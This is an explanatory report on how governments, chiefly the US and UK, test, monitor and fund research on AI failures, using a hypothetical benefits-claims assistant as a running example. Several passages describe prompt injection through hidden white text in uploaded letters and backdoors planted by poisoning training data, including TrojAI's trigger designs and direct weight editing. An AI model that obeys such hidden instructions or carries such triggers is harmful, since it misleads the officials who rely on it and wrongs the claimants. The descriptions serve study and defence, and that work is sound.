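# Continuing safety, security and trustworthiness research for government AI systems

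## Why one round of testing is not enough

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide benefit claims, read medical scans, sift intelligence, allocate police patrols and plan military operations. An agency normally tests such a system before use, and a responsible official then approves it. Governments increasingly tell their agencies to keep studying how AI systems fail after approval, and to revise their rules as they learn. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives this instruction to American defence and intelligence bodies. One round of testing is not enough because suppliers change their models, the conditions of use change, attackers adapt, and the science of testing AI is still immature.

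Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI assistant that reads 200,000 claims a year and recommends a decision on each one to a caseworker. Before launch, the agency tests it on 1,000 old claims for which experts have agreed the right outcome, and it gets 40 of them wrong, or 4%. At that rate it would make 8,000 wrong recommendations a year, about 150 a week. Because the test used only a sample of claims, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%, or 5,600 to 10,400 claims a year. The agency might still be right to approve the assistant if, for example, caseworkers make more mistakes without it. But the 4% is an estimate for one version of the model, tested on past claims from people who were not trying to fool it.

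### How an approval goes out of date

The agency in the example did not build its assistant. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can retrain it, adjust its filters or retire the version the agency tested, sometimes without changing the product's name. If an update raised the error rate from 4% to 6%, claimants would face 4,000 more wrong recommendations a year. In NSPM-11, the White House tells national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause gives an agency warning and a veto, but the old test results do not carry over to the new version, so someone still has to test it before the agency approves it. An agency can also keep its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download. That copy does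 not change unless the agency changes it, so the agency has to install any fixes itself.

A model's performance can decline even if nobody changes the model, because the cases it handles change. The legislature may create a new disability benefit, the agency may redesign its form, or a factory may close and leave hundreds of people filing claims with work histories unlike any in the old files. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the data a system receives in use differs from the data developers used to build or test it. The agency's 1,000 old claims contain no examples of the new benefit, so the 4% figure is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle it. Conventional software will often reject a form it has no code for, but a language model is likely to produce a fluent recommendation anyway. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a similar reason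 for monitoring AI after release: its novel properties "introduce variability and manifest in unpredictable ways".

Attackers pose a different problem because they choose their inputs. A claimant could hide a line of white text in an uploaded letter, telling the assistant to recommend approval. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions in material it reads, against its user's wishes. Someone with access to a model's training could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. An error rate from a random sample of honest claims provides almost no information about either threat. A fraudster who finds wording that works can use it repeatedly, then try another version when the agency blocks it. Testers can include every attack they know of on the day of approval and still miss one invented a month later.

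Officials group the tests under the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing and evaluation mean running the system and judging the results. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. A system can pass one check and fail the other. If the contract allows 5% of recommendations to be wrong, an assistant with a 4% error rate passes verification. It may still fail validation if it gives no reasons for its recommendations, because caseworkers need reasons to write a lawful decision letter.

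NIST's drafts show how much of this remains open. Its *Outline* for a proposed standard on testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some are immature. NIST lists the standard as a draft outline. Once complete, it will go to a standards organisation, which may well change it. In another draft, for a testing framework called "TEVV-Athlon", NIST invites comment on how to define the four terms in TEVV. A further draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, meaning how much a system adds to what a person could do without it ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI). It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

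Any agency can count errors on 1,000 claims, but there is no agreed method for the harder judgements, such as which 1,000 claims to pick, or how to test an assistant that sends letters and changes records as well as giving advice. Standards bodies' requests for comments are routine and do not mean that existing tests are worthless.

### The properties that testers look for

Safety is freedom from unintended harm, so it is a safety failure when the claims assistant misreads a date and recommends refusing someone who qualifies. Security is protection against people who try to make a system fail or leak information, such as a claimant who works out how to get the assistant to disclose another claimant's medical history. The same flaw can cause both kinds of failure. If the assistant has trouble reading blurred scans, it can make mistakes on ordinary claims, and a fraudster can exploit the weakness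 by blurring scans on purpose. Trustworthiness covers the properties that justify relying on a system, including reliability, robustness, security, privacy, fairness and explainability.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25, a national security memorandum of October 2024, had the same three priorities, according to the think tank R Street. NSPM-11, which replaced that memorandum in June 2026, defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design onwards. It also defines four engineering properties, but does not define safety or trustworthiness.

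| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | For the hypothetical claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | The error rate stays within the agreed limit on the kinds of claim in the original test |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside "intended operating conditions" | The error rate stays within the limit when a new form or benefit arrives |
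| Steerability | The ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives | Engineers can get the model to apply the agency's rules of evidence consistently |
| Controllability | The ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it | Staff can spot a run of bad recommendations, switch the assistant off and reopen the cases |

A test before launch provides evidence mostly about reliability, because reliability is relative to "given conditions" and the testers chose those conditions. It provides much weaker evidence of robustness. Steerability concerns the model's own workings, while controllability depends heavily on the people and records around it. An agency with a hard-to-steer model can therefore still prevent much of the harm if its staff notice mistakes and have the power to act. The definitions don't specify what "as required" means,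 so the agency has to decide, for example, whether 8,000 wrong recommendations a year from the claims assistant are acceptable.

Fairness is not one of the four technical properties. Suppose the assistant were wrong on 22% of claims from the tenth of claimants who write in a second language, and on 2% of all the others. It would make 4,400 errors in the small group and 3,600 in the large one, and the overall error rate would still be exactly 4%. An agency that looked only at the overall rate would call the assistant reliable. NSPM-11 covers privacy, civil liberties and ideological bias separately, as obligations on commanders and agency heads.

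### Research and monitoring

Monitoring and research can both follow an approval, and policy documents often don't distinguish between them. Monitoring means checking one system in use, while research means learning what can go wrong with systems of that kind and how to prevent it.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency re-decide 200 randomly chosen claims each week without seeing the assistant's recommendations. A supplier's update has just raised the assistant's error rate from 4% to 6%, so the caseworkers find about 12 errors a week instead of about 8. Chance alone commonly moves the weekly count by about 3, so one bad week is weak evidence that the assistant has got worse. After four weeks they have found about 48 errors where they expected 32, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. By then the assistant has made about 300 more wrong recommendations than it would have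 made without the update.

At that point, the agency knows from monitoring that something is wrong, but it does not yet know why the update did the damage, whether rival models have the same weakness, or which test before launch would have caught it. Answering those questions takes research, and the answers would help every agency that uses a similar assistant. An agency that only monitors may keep finding the same kind of fault in one system after another.

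Monitoring also depends on research for its methods. NIST's testing centre held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses this material to propose categories of monitoring and lists the gaps, barriers and open questions in each. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on basic methods, which suggests that many organisations are improvising, although workshops cannot measure how common each difficulty is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* highlights gaps in standards, in data sharing and in what organisations can see of the underlying infrastructure. These gaps could leave the benefits agency with no standard for its weekly check, no view of what the supplier changed, and no way to learn that another department met the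 same fault in the spring.

### Who does the work

In the United States the rules, the research and the testing belong to different bodies, and Britain has a testing institute of its own:

- The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, sets the rules for civilian agencies' use of AI, at present in a memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21.
- The Committee on National Security Systems shares with that office the task of writing AI policy for national security systems, the government's information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions.
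- The National Security Agency has an AI Security Center that works with companies to protect advanced models, and the agency helps to write TEVV methods for national security.
- NIST, part of the Commerce Department, carries out research and writes guidelines, and it helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside NIST, tests American and foreign models.
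- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing and research body, and has done joint work with CAISSI.

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as continuing the institute's core mission. NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same partner departments as the Department of Commerce listed for CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems. Because this work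 concerns national security, the benefits agency would have to check for itself whether an assistant reads benefit claims correctly.

The latest name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The legal meaning did not change. SI now refers to whatever the U.S. Code's *Definitions* treat as AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that older rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

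In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found departments using both "AI" and "superintelligence", sometimes on the same page. A federal "SI evaluation" from late 2026 is therefore an evaluation of AI in the ordinary sense, and the system may be quite modest.

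### From duty to rule

The bodies above work in a cycle. A legislature or a president imposes a duty to keep studying how AI systems fail, and someone has to fund the research. Scientists and government testers run tests and pass their findings to the rule-makers, who change the rules. The new rules then shape the next round of research. NSPM-11 covers part of most of these stages. It imposes a duty to prioritise research on the four properties, orders standard TEVV methods, and requires a yearly review of each agency's guidance.

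For the claims assistant, one full cycle might begin when a publicly funded laboratory finds a way to steer such assistants with hidden text. Government testers then reproduce the attack on products that agencies have bought. Based on the result, the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to strip hidden text from uploads before any model processes them. This makes the benefits agency safer, even though it did not know about the attack.

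The cycle can stop at any handover. Funding may not arrive, because the part of NSPM-11's research clause about building up capabilities and best practices applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Testers may not share a finding, or a rule-maker may not read it. The cycle can also run too slowly to keep up with new models. According to NIST, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, 59 days later. At that pace, a single developer would release about six versions between yearly reviews.

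## What laws and orders require

American laws and presidential orders contain three duties relevant to failures in government AI systems. Agencies may have to do or fund research, test and monitor the systems they use, or revise their rules as they learn. An agency can meet every monitoring rule without doing any research. One document often contains more than one of these duties, each with its own deadline and exceptions.

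### Research

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), requires the president to run a national initiative that includes "sustained and consistent support" for AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, must fund work on AI, including work that helps make systems trustworthy. The Energy Department must fund projects on a list of topics that includes explainability, bias, and "safety and robustness". The Act does not set a share of the money for any topic, so an agency could comply while spending most of it on making AI more capable.

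The Act authorised $868 million for the NSF's AI research and education in the 2021 financial year, rising to about $1.06 billion in 2025. Congress votes separately on whether to provide the money, and the Act gives no figures for years after 2025. The initiative ends on 1 January 2031, a date unchanged in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024).

Congress left NIST more discretion. Under its section of the U.S. Code, NIST "shall" support technical standards for trustworthy AI. Its director "may" support research on measuring safety and robustness and set up testbeds to study what makes systems fail, but would not breach the section by doing neither. H.R. 8516, a bill in Congress, would write NIST's testing centre into law and assign it research on reliability, robustness, security and safety, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

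The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) would have provided a research test bed at the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and given qualified researchers access to companies' proprietary models, but the bill did not become law in that form. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, which did become law, makes the center responsible for guidance against attacks on AI and for promoting secure ways to adopt it.

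For defence and intelligence, the broadest research duty comes from the president, and it changed in June 2026. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told eight agencies to give priority to research on AI safety and trustworthiness, and on security, robustness and reliability. It suggested six topics:

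- interpretability, which means working out how a model's internal processing leads to its output;
- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification;
- technologies that protect privacy;
- techniques to reduce risks to civil liberties and human rights;
- the way people and AI systems interact;
- the social and technical effects of detecting and labelling synthetic content, such as faked videos.

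NSPM-11 replaced all this with two sentences.

| | NSM-25, section 3.3(h) (October 2024) | NSPM-11, section 5(d) (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prioritise research | Defense, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the NSF, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | "Agencies", with none named |
| Required subject | Safety and trustworthiness; security, robustness and reliability | Technologies that enable reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability |
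| Suggested topics | The six above | None |
| Main qualification | "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" | "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections" |
| Deadline or spending target | None | None |

Both memoranda include reliability and robustness, and the newer one adds steerability and controllability. It drops security from the general research duty, but the White House tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint security research that the companies could not do alone.

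NSM-25 said only that the work "may include" the six topics, so their loss matters less than it may seem. Under NSPM-11, an agency can still study interpretability as a route to steerability, and how people use AI as part of controllability. Research on privacy and civil liberties could come under "constitutional protections", but labelling synthetic content is harder to fit in.

A bigger change may be in who receives the instruction. NSM-25 gave the Department of Commerce and the NSF research duties by name, but NSPM-11's 15 addressees include neither the Secretary of Commerce nor the director of the NSF. The word "agencies" is broad enough to cover both, but NSPM-11 gives neither a specific task. Commerce, which is NIST's parent department, and the NSF are two of the government's main links to civilian AI science. Both still have their duties and powers under the 2020 Act.

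The purpose of the research is also narrower in NSPM-11. NSM-25's section aimed to "improve foundational understanding", whereas NSPM-11 calls for research and development of technologies. If a laboratory showed that no existing filter reliably catches instructions hidden in uploaded letters, it would improve understanding without producing a technology, which fits the older wording better.

### Testing and monitoring

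Civilian agencies have the most detailed testing rules, which come from M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules cover high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on matters such as rights, services, health or safety. AI that plays this role in deciding benefit claims is presumed to be high-impact, and it is not exempt just because a caseworker makes the final decision. The benefits agency would therefore have to follow seven minimum practices for its claims assistant.

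| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run tests that reflect expected results in the real world, and plan how to reduce risks | Without access to the code, model or data, it can query the service or send test data to the supplier |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects; obtain a review from someone outside the development team; have an official sign to accept the risk | It updates the assessment "periodically" and "as appropriate" |
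| Ongoing monitoring | Test the system and have people review it, looking for harm and for changes in the system or its context | "Where feasible" |
| Staff training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | It decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeals process may be enough |
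| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes from its minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and the agency decides which ones qualify. A three-month trial in one regional office would probably qualify, and a two-year trial covering a third of the country's claims probably would not.

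A Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, but must conclude in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and publish a summary with the reasons, so far as law and policy allow. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) calls for information on waivers alongside each agency's yearly inventory of AI uses.

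A short-staffed benefits agency might argue that checking 200 claims a week by hand takes too many caseworkers from their normal work. Its own Chief AI Officer, whom M-25-21 also makes responsible for promoting AI adoption, would decide whether that was an unacceptable impediment. Publication does limit this power, but it comes after the decision.

None of the seven practices requires agencies to do research. Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes after launch, and the agency must respond with suitable fixes. If an update made the claims assistant worse, the agency could comply by restoring the old version without looking for the cause. M-25-21 directs agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, which would help if one of them had investigated the cause. It also requires the larger agencies' AI strategies to include plans for tools and capacity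 to support their own AI research, but that research need not be about failures.

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices for their other systems, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages them to comply. NSM-25 used to fill part of this gap. It required agencies to monitor, assess and reduce nine kinds of risk, including danger to life, discrimination, leaks of training data and deliberate manipulation. It also called for a separate framework with minimum practices, including testing and ongoing monitoring, for high-impact uses. Agencies that ran or funded safety tests had to share the results with the US AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

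NSPM-11 says that "rigorous" measures, including TEVV, shall assure the security and reliability of AI across the national security agencies, and leaves most of the detail to later documents:

- By 3 September 2026, White House officials had to produce a plan for access to computing. The plan "should include" an AI test range, where agencies could try out systems for national security, if Congress provides the money.
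- By 3 October, defence and intelligence leaders had to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices.
- By the same date, they had to submit standard TEVV methods for White House review. These had to include methods for checking that high-security systems conform to requirements, and for sustaining those systems.

Those dates have passed. The test range is the least certain of the three because only a plan was required, and the plan could be finished on time without a range ever opening. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) links NSPM-11 to an executive order three days earlier that set up voluntary assessments of advanced models' cyber capabilities.

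Congress has put some testing duties for defence and intelligence into statute, so a new president cannot simply rescind them. These duties are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for the 2026 financial year, one of the yearly laws that set defence policy. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to have assessed all its "major" AI systems by January 2028. The framework must cover testing procedures, performance standards, documentation and security. It must also let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other agencies. LawAI, a legal research group, lists this section among the act's most important for the oversight of AI.

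To count as major, a system must be tied to an important information system and have at least 500 users in the department each year. A tool that helps 40 analysts choose military targets would therefore fall outside the required assessments, however serious its mistakes, unless the Pentagon chose to include it.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI, covering threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and data leaks. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The same law bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from several countries, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the defence secretary may waive the ban for research and evaluation.

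Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), the head of each intelligence agency "shall track and evaluate" the performance of the agency's AI, including its safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. This sentence is unusually firm because it isn't qualified by "as appropriate", but it sets no deadline or method and doesn't require agencies to report the results. The next section requires testing standards for models that are widely available to the public, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Lawfare describes those standards as based on risk, which should mean more demanding tests for more dangerous uses.

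### Revising the rules

NSPM-11 requires the heads of defence and intelligence agencies to review their AI guidance every year and update it "as necessary". The Pentagon must also review its directive on autonomy in weapons every year. NSM-25, issued under the previous president, already required department heads to review their guidance on AI in national security systems annually.

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of many NSM-25 requirements that accompanied the annual review. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute had to report to the president at least once a year on what its tests had found, whether the fixes worked, and whether the scientific methods behind the tests were good enough. The Energy Department had to assess its methods for testing nuclear risks in the same way. These reports would have shown the limits of the science to the people who could change the rules. NSM-25 also required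 an annual meeting to align departments' guidance, and it required departments to publish their guidance where feasible. NSPM-11 does call for reporting requirements in a new policy for national security systems.

The White House says NSPM-11's annual review is meant to reflect "the evolving state of AI technology". An official could satisfy that wording by adding a paragraph about new AI agents, without studying how the agency's existing systems fail.

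The reviews in other documents run on different schedules:

- The strategic plan under the 2020 Act needs an update at least every three years. It has to guide, among other things, how agencies support research on safety, security and bias.
- NIST must update its voluntary risk management framework "periodically", with no fixed interval.
- Civilian agencies had 270 days to bring their internal policies into line with M-25-21, and most must publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036.
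- The Pentagon had to review its AI security practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026, identifying gaps and recommending action.

Most of these duties are scheduled by date. M-25-21 makes a useful exception for individual systems by requiring an agency's impact assessment to include plans for reassessment after a "significant modification", a change big enough to make earlier tests misleading. A supplier's update that increased the claims assistant's error rate by half could well qualify. But the agency can't apply the rule until it discovers the change, and the rule covers one system's assessment, not the policy that governs every system of that kind.

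The Pentagon's security report comes closest to linking findings with revision. Officials had to examine how well current practices work, identify gaps in them, and say what new powers or resources they need. However, the section requires only one such report.

### The dispute over NSPM-11

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the replacement of NSM-25 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Supporters and critics of NSPM-11 could both accept that description, but they disagree about how burdensome the older rules were and how much protection they gave.

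In NSPM-11, the Trump administration blames its predecessors for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. NSM-25 did involve a lot of process. It ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and required boards, inventories, reports and coordination groups. These all take staff time, and a slow approval can leave analysts or soldiers with worse tools.

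NSPM-11 gives no figure for the delay, however, and NSM-25 told agencies to speed up the responsible approval of AI for national security systems. NSM-25 also set up a working group to recommend faster purchasing and make it easier for inexperienced contractors to compete, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of relying on one supplier. The rules may still have slowed agencies down, but showing that would require records of how long approvals took before and after the rules took effect.

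The privacy group EPIC disagrees, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. NSPM-11's text partly supports this criticism. NSM-25 required a framework that named prohibited uses, set minimum practices for high-impact AI, and made agencies keep a yearly inventory and protect whistleblowers. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and contains no such list.

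NSPM-11 keeps agency leaders accountable for protecting civil liberties, and it ordered a new policy for national security systems within 90 days. That policy "should maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If officials copied M-25-21's seven minimum practices into it, they would restore much of what NSM-25 had required on testing, monitoring and oversight, but not its bans on certain uses or its whistleblower protections, because M-25-21 has neither. EPIC's claims about the memorandum itself are well supported, but how much protection people lost depends on the policy that followed.

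In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations found strengths and shortcomings in the memorandum and set out what Congress should do next. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the memorandum's focus on technical talent, secure computing and testing infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

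The case against NSPM-11 is weaker on research into failures than on safeguards. NSM-25 was more specific about which agencies had to do research and on what topics, but the duty applied only "as appropriate". NSPM-11's opening instruction on research omits that phrase and calls for work on properties that any safe system needs. Neither memorandum required a minimum amount of research or set aside money for it.

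### Whether anyone can enforce "shall prioritise"

A member of the public cannot use NSPM-11 to make an agency do research. The White House states that the memorandum creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its officials. NSM-25 contained the same standard clause. The Office of Management and Budget describes M-25-21 as governing agencies' own use of AI without creating rights or obligations for the public. If an AI assistant wrongly turned down a benefits claim, the claimant might have a case under benefits law, but not under these memoranda.

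Even an official with full authority would struggle to prove a breach of the research duty. If a department with $100 million for AI research raised its spending on robustness from $5 million to $6 million, it could say it had given robustness priority because that budget grew by 20%. A critic could reply that 94% of the money still goes elsewhere. NSPM-11 provides no baseline, minimum share or reporting date that would settle the argument. Both memoranda also make everything in them "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a department with no money for the work could cite that clause as its reason for not doing it.

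The president can still enforce the duty by questioning, directing or dismissing agency heads, but can also revoke it. NSM-25 required several departments to report to the president on all their tasks every year for at least five years. The first reports were due in July 2025, and President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, before the second were due.

The government has more direct control over its suppliers. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). A supplier could then lose business over an unreliable system, while the agency that bought it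 would face no comparable penalty for neglecting research into the cause.

Congress can require reports, call officials to hearings and attach money to particular research. Under the defence act, the Pentagon must brief congressional committees within 30 days of completing each stage of its AI assessments. The research duty in NSPM-11 has no such deadline. To find out whether an agency gives priority to studying failures, members of Congress would have to look at what it spends and which projects it funds.

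## Research programmes that governments fund

Governments pay for research into AI failures in three main ways. They can hire rival teams to work on one defined problem, give grants to researchers who propose their own questions, or employ scientists directly. The choice affects which questions researchers answer and how much an agency can rely on the answers.

### How a competitive programme works

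A competitive programme starts with a problem statement. Suppose the government wanted a filter to protect the benefits agency's claims assistant from instructions hidden in uploaded letters. It might ask for software that catches 80% of such letters in the first year and 95% in the second, while blocking no more than 1 in 100 harmless ones. Several teams win contracts to attempt this. An independent evaluator assembles a large set of harmless and doctored letters, gives the teams some to practise on, and keeps the rest hidden. At the end of each phase, the evaluator runs every team's software on the hidden letters, and the funder can drop teams that miss the target. In the final step, which officials call transfer, an agency takes over the best software and pays someone to maintain it.

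Some letters are hidden because a team that could see the whole test might, perhaps without meaning to, build a filter that recognises those letters and little else. A shared test also makes failure informative. One laboratory may fail because its idea was poor, but if five good teams miss the same target, the problem is probably hard.

This design works only if the funder can write the test in advance. Grants are better for questions such as "how would we tell whether a model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend?", because nobody yet knows how to score an answer.

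| | Competitive programme | Open grants | Research inside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The funder | Researchers, within a broad theme | Government scientists and their managers |
| Who checks the result | An independent evaluator with hidden data | Other researchers, mostly after publication | Colleagues, and outsiders if the scientists publish |
| Main advantage | Comparable results on one problem | Ideas the funder had not thought of | Access to secrets and unreleased models |
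| Main risk | Teams tune their software to the test | Nobody turns the findings into something an agency can use | Managers can hold back awkward results |
| Example | TrojAI, on hidden behaviours in models | The UK's Alignment Project | UK AISI's work on poisoned training data |

### What governments spend

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would put the British figure at roughly $80 million. Both budgets cover testing and other work as well as research. CAISSI's budget is also less than 1% of what Congress authorised for the National Science Foundation's AI research and education in 2025. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre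 more money. Some people think its new informal reporting line to the White House could help it get more, while critics worry about its independence.

Britain has put much of its grant money into alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists it as a £15 million global fund. At the launch, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private funders for commercial ideas. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described the money as a meaningful addition to the field's existing funding, and quoted UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" given the pace of AI development.

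The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. GovConExec put it at more than $36.3 million. The first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. Griffin (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about 1 in 13 succeeded. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but the field seems shorter of money than of willing researchers.

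Part of the £27 million comes from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Their support pays for research that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund or go without, but it also means that companies are helping to fund research into the faults of products like their own. An advisory board guides the project, and five of its seven members work at universities. Canada's AI Safety Institute and its Australian equivalent are also among the funders, but the British announcement gives no figure for either country.

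The grants have been less regular than the government suggested in February, when it said a second round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that the project is closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university group that had planned its hiring around the second round would have had to find other money. Research on AI failures often takes several years, so an uncertain grant timetable can harm it almost as much as a small budget.

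A smaller British programme is closer to the benefits agency's problems. UK AISI's systemic safety grants fund research on what happens when organisations build AI into services such as healthcare and energy. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in total, with larger awards planned. The Alignment Project has nearly seven times as much money. That balance makes sense if the gravest danger is a very capable system that people cannot control, but it makes less sense to an agency mainly worried about an ordinary model making routine mistakes in its work on 200,000 claims a year.

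### TrojAI and the problem of backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran one of the longest competitive programmes on AI security, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and began work in 2020. At first the teams only had to detect backdoors. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more types of AI and added the task of removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's methods and results.

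An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, until its answers match the examples it receives, including the poisoned ones. For TrojAI's early rounds, the evaluators trained models to recognise traffic signs. They put a small coloured polygon on some pictures of one sign and labelled those pictures as a different sign. The model learned to recognise ordinary signs correctly, but to give the wrong answer when the polygon was present. Such a model passes ordinary tests because the test pictures do not contain the polygon.

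The evaluators then made subtler triggers. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others tinted the whole picture. In an object-detection model, a patch on one zebra made the model miss that zebra but still find the others. Attackers who can reach the finished model may not need to poison any data, because they can edit the weights directly or build the backdoor into the model's structure.

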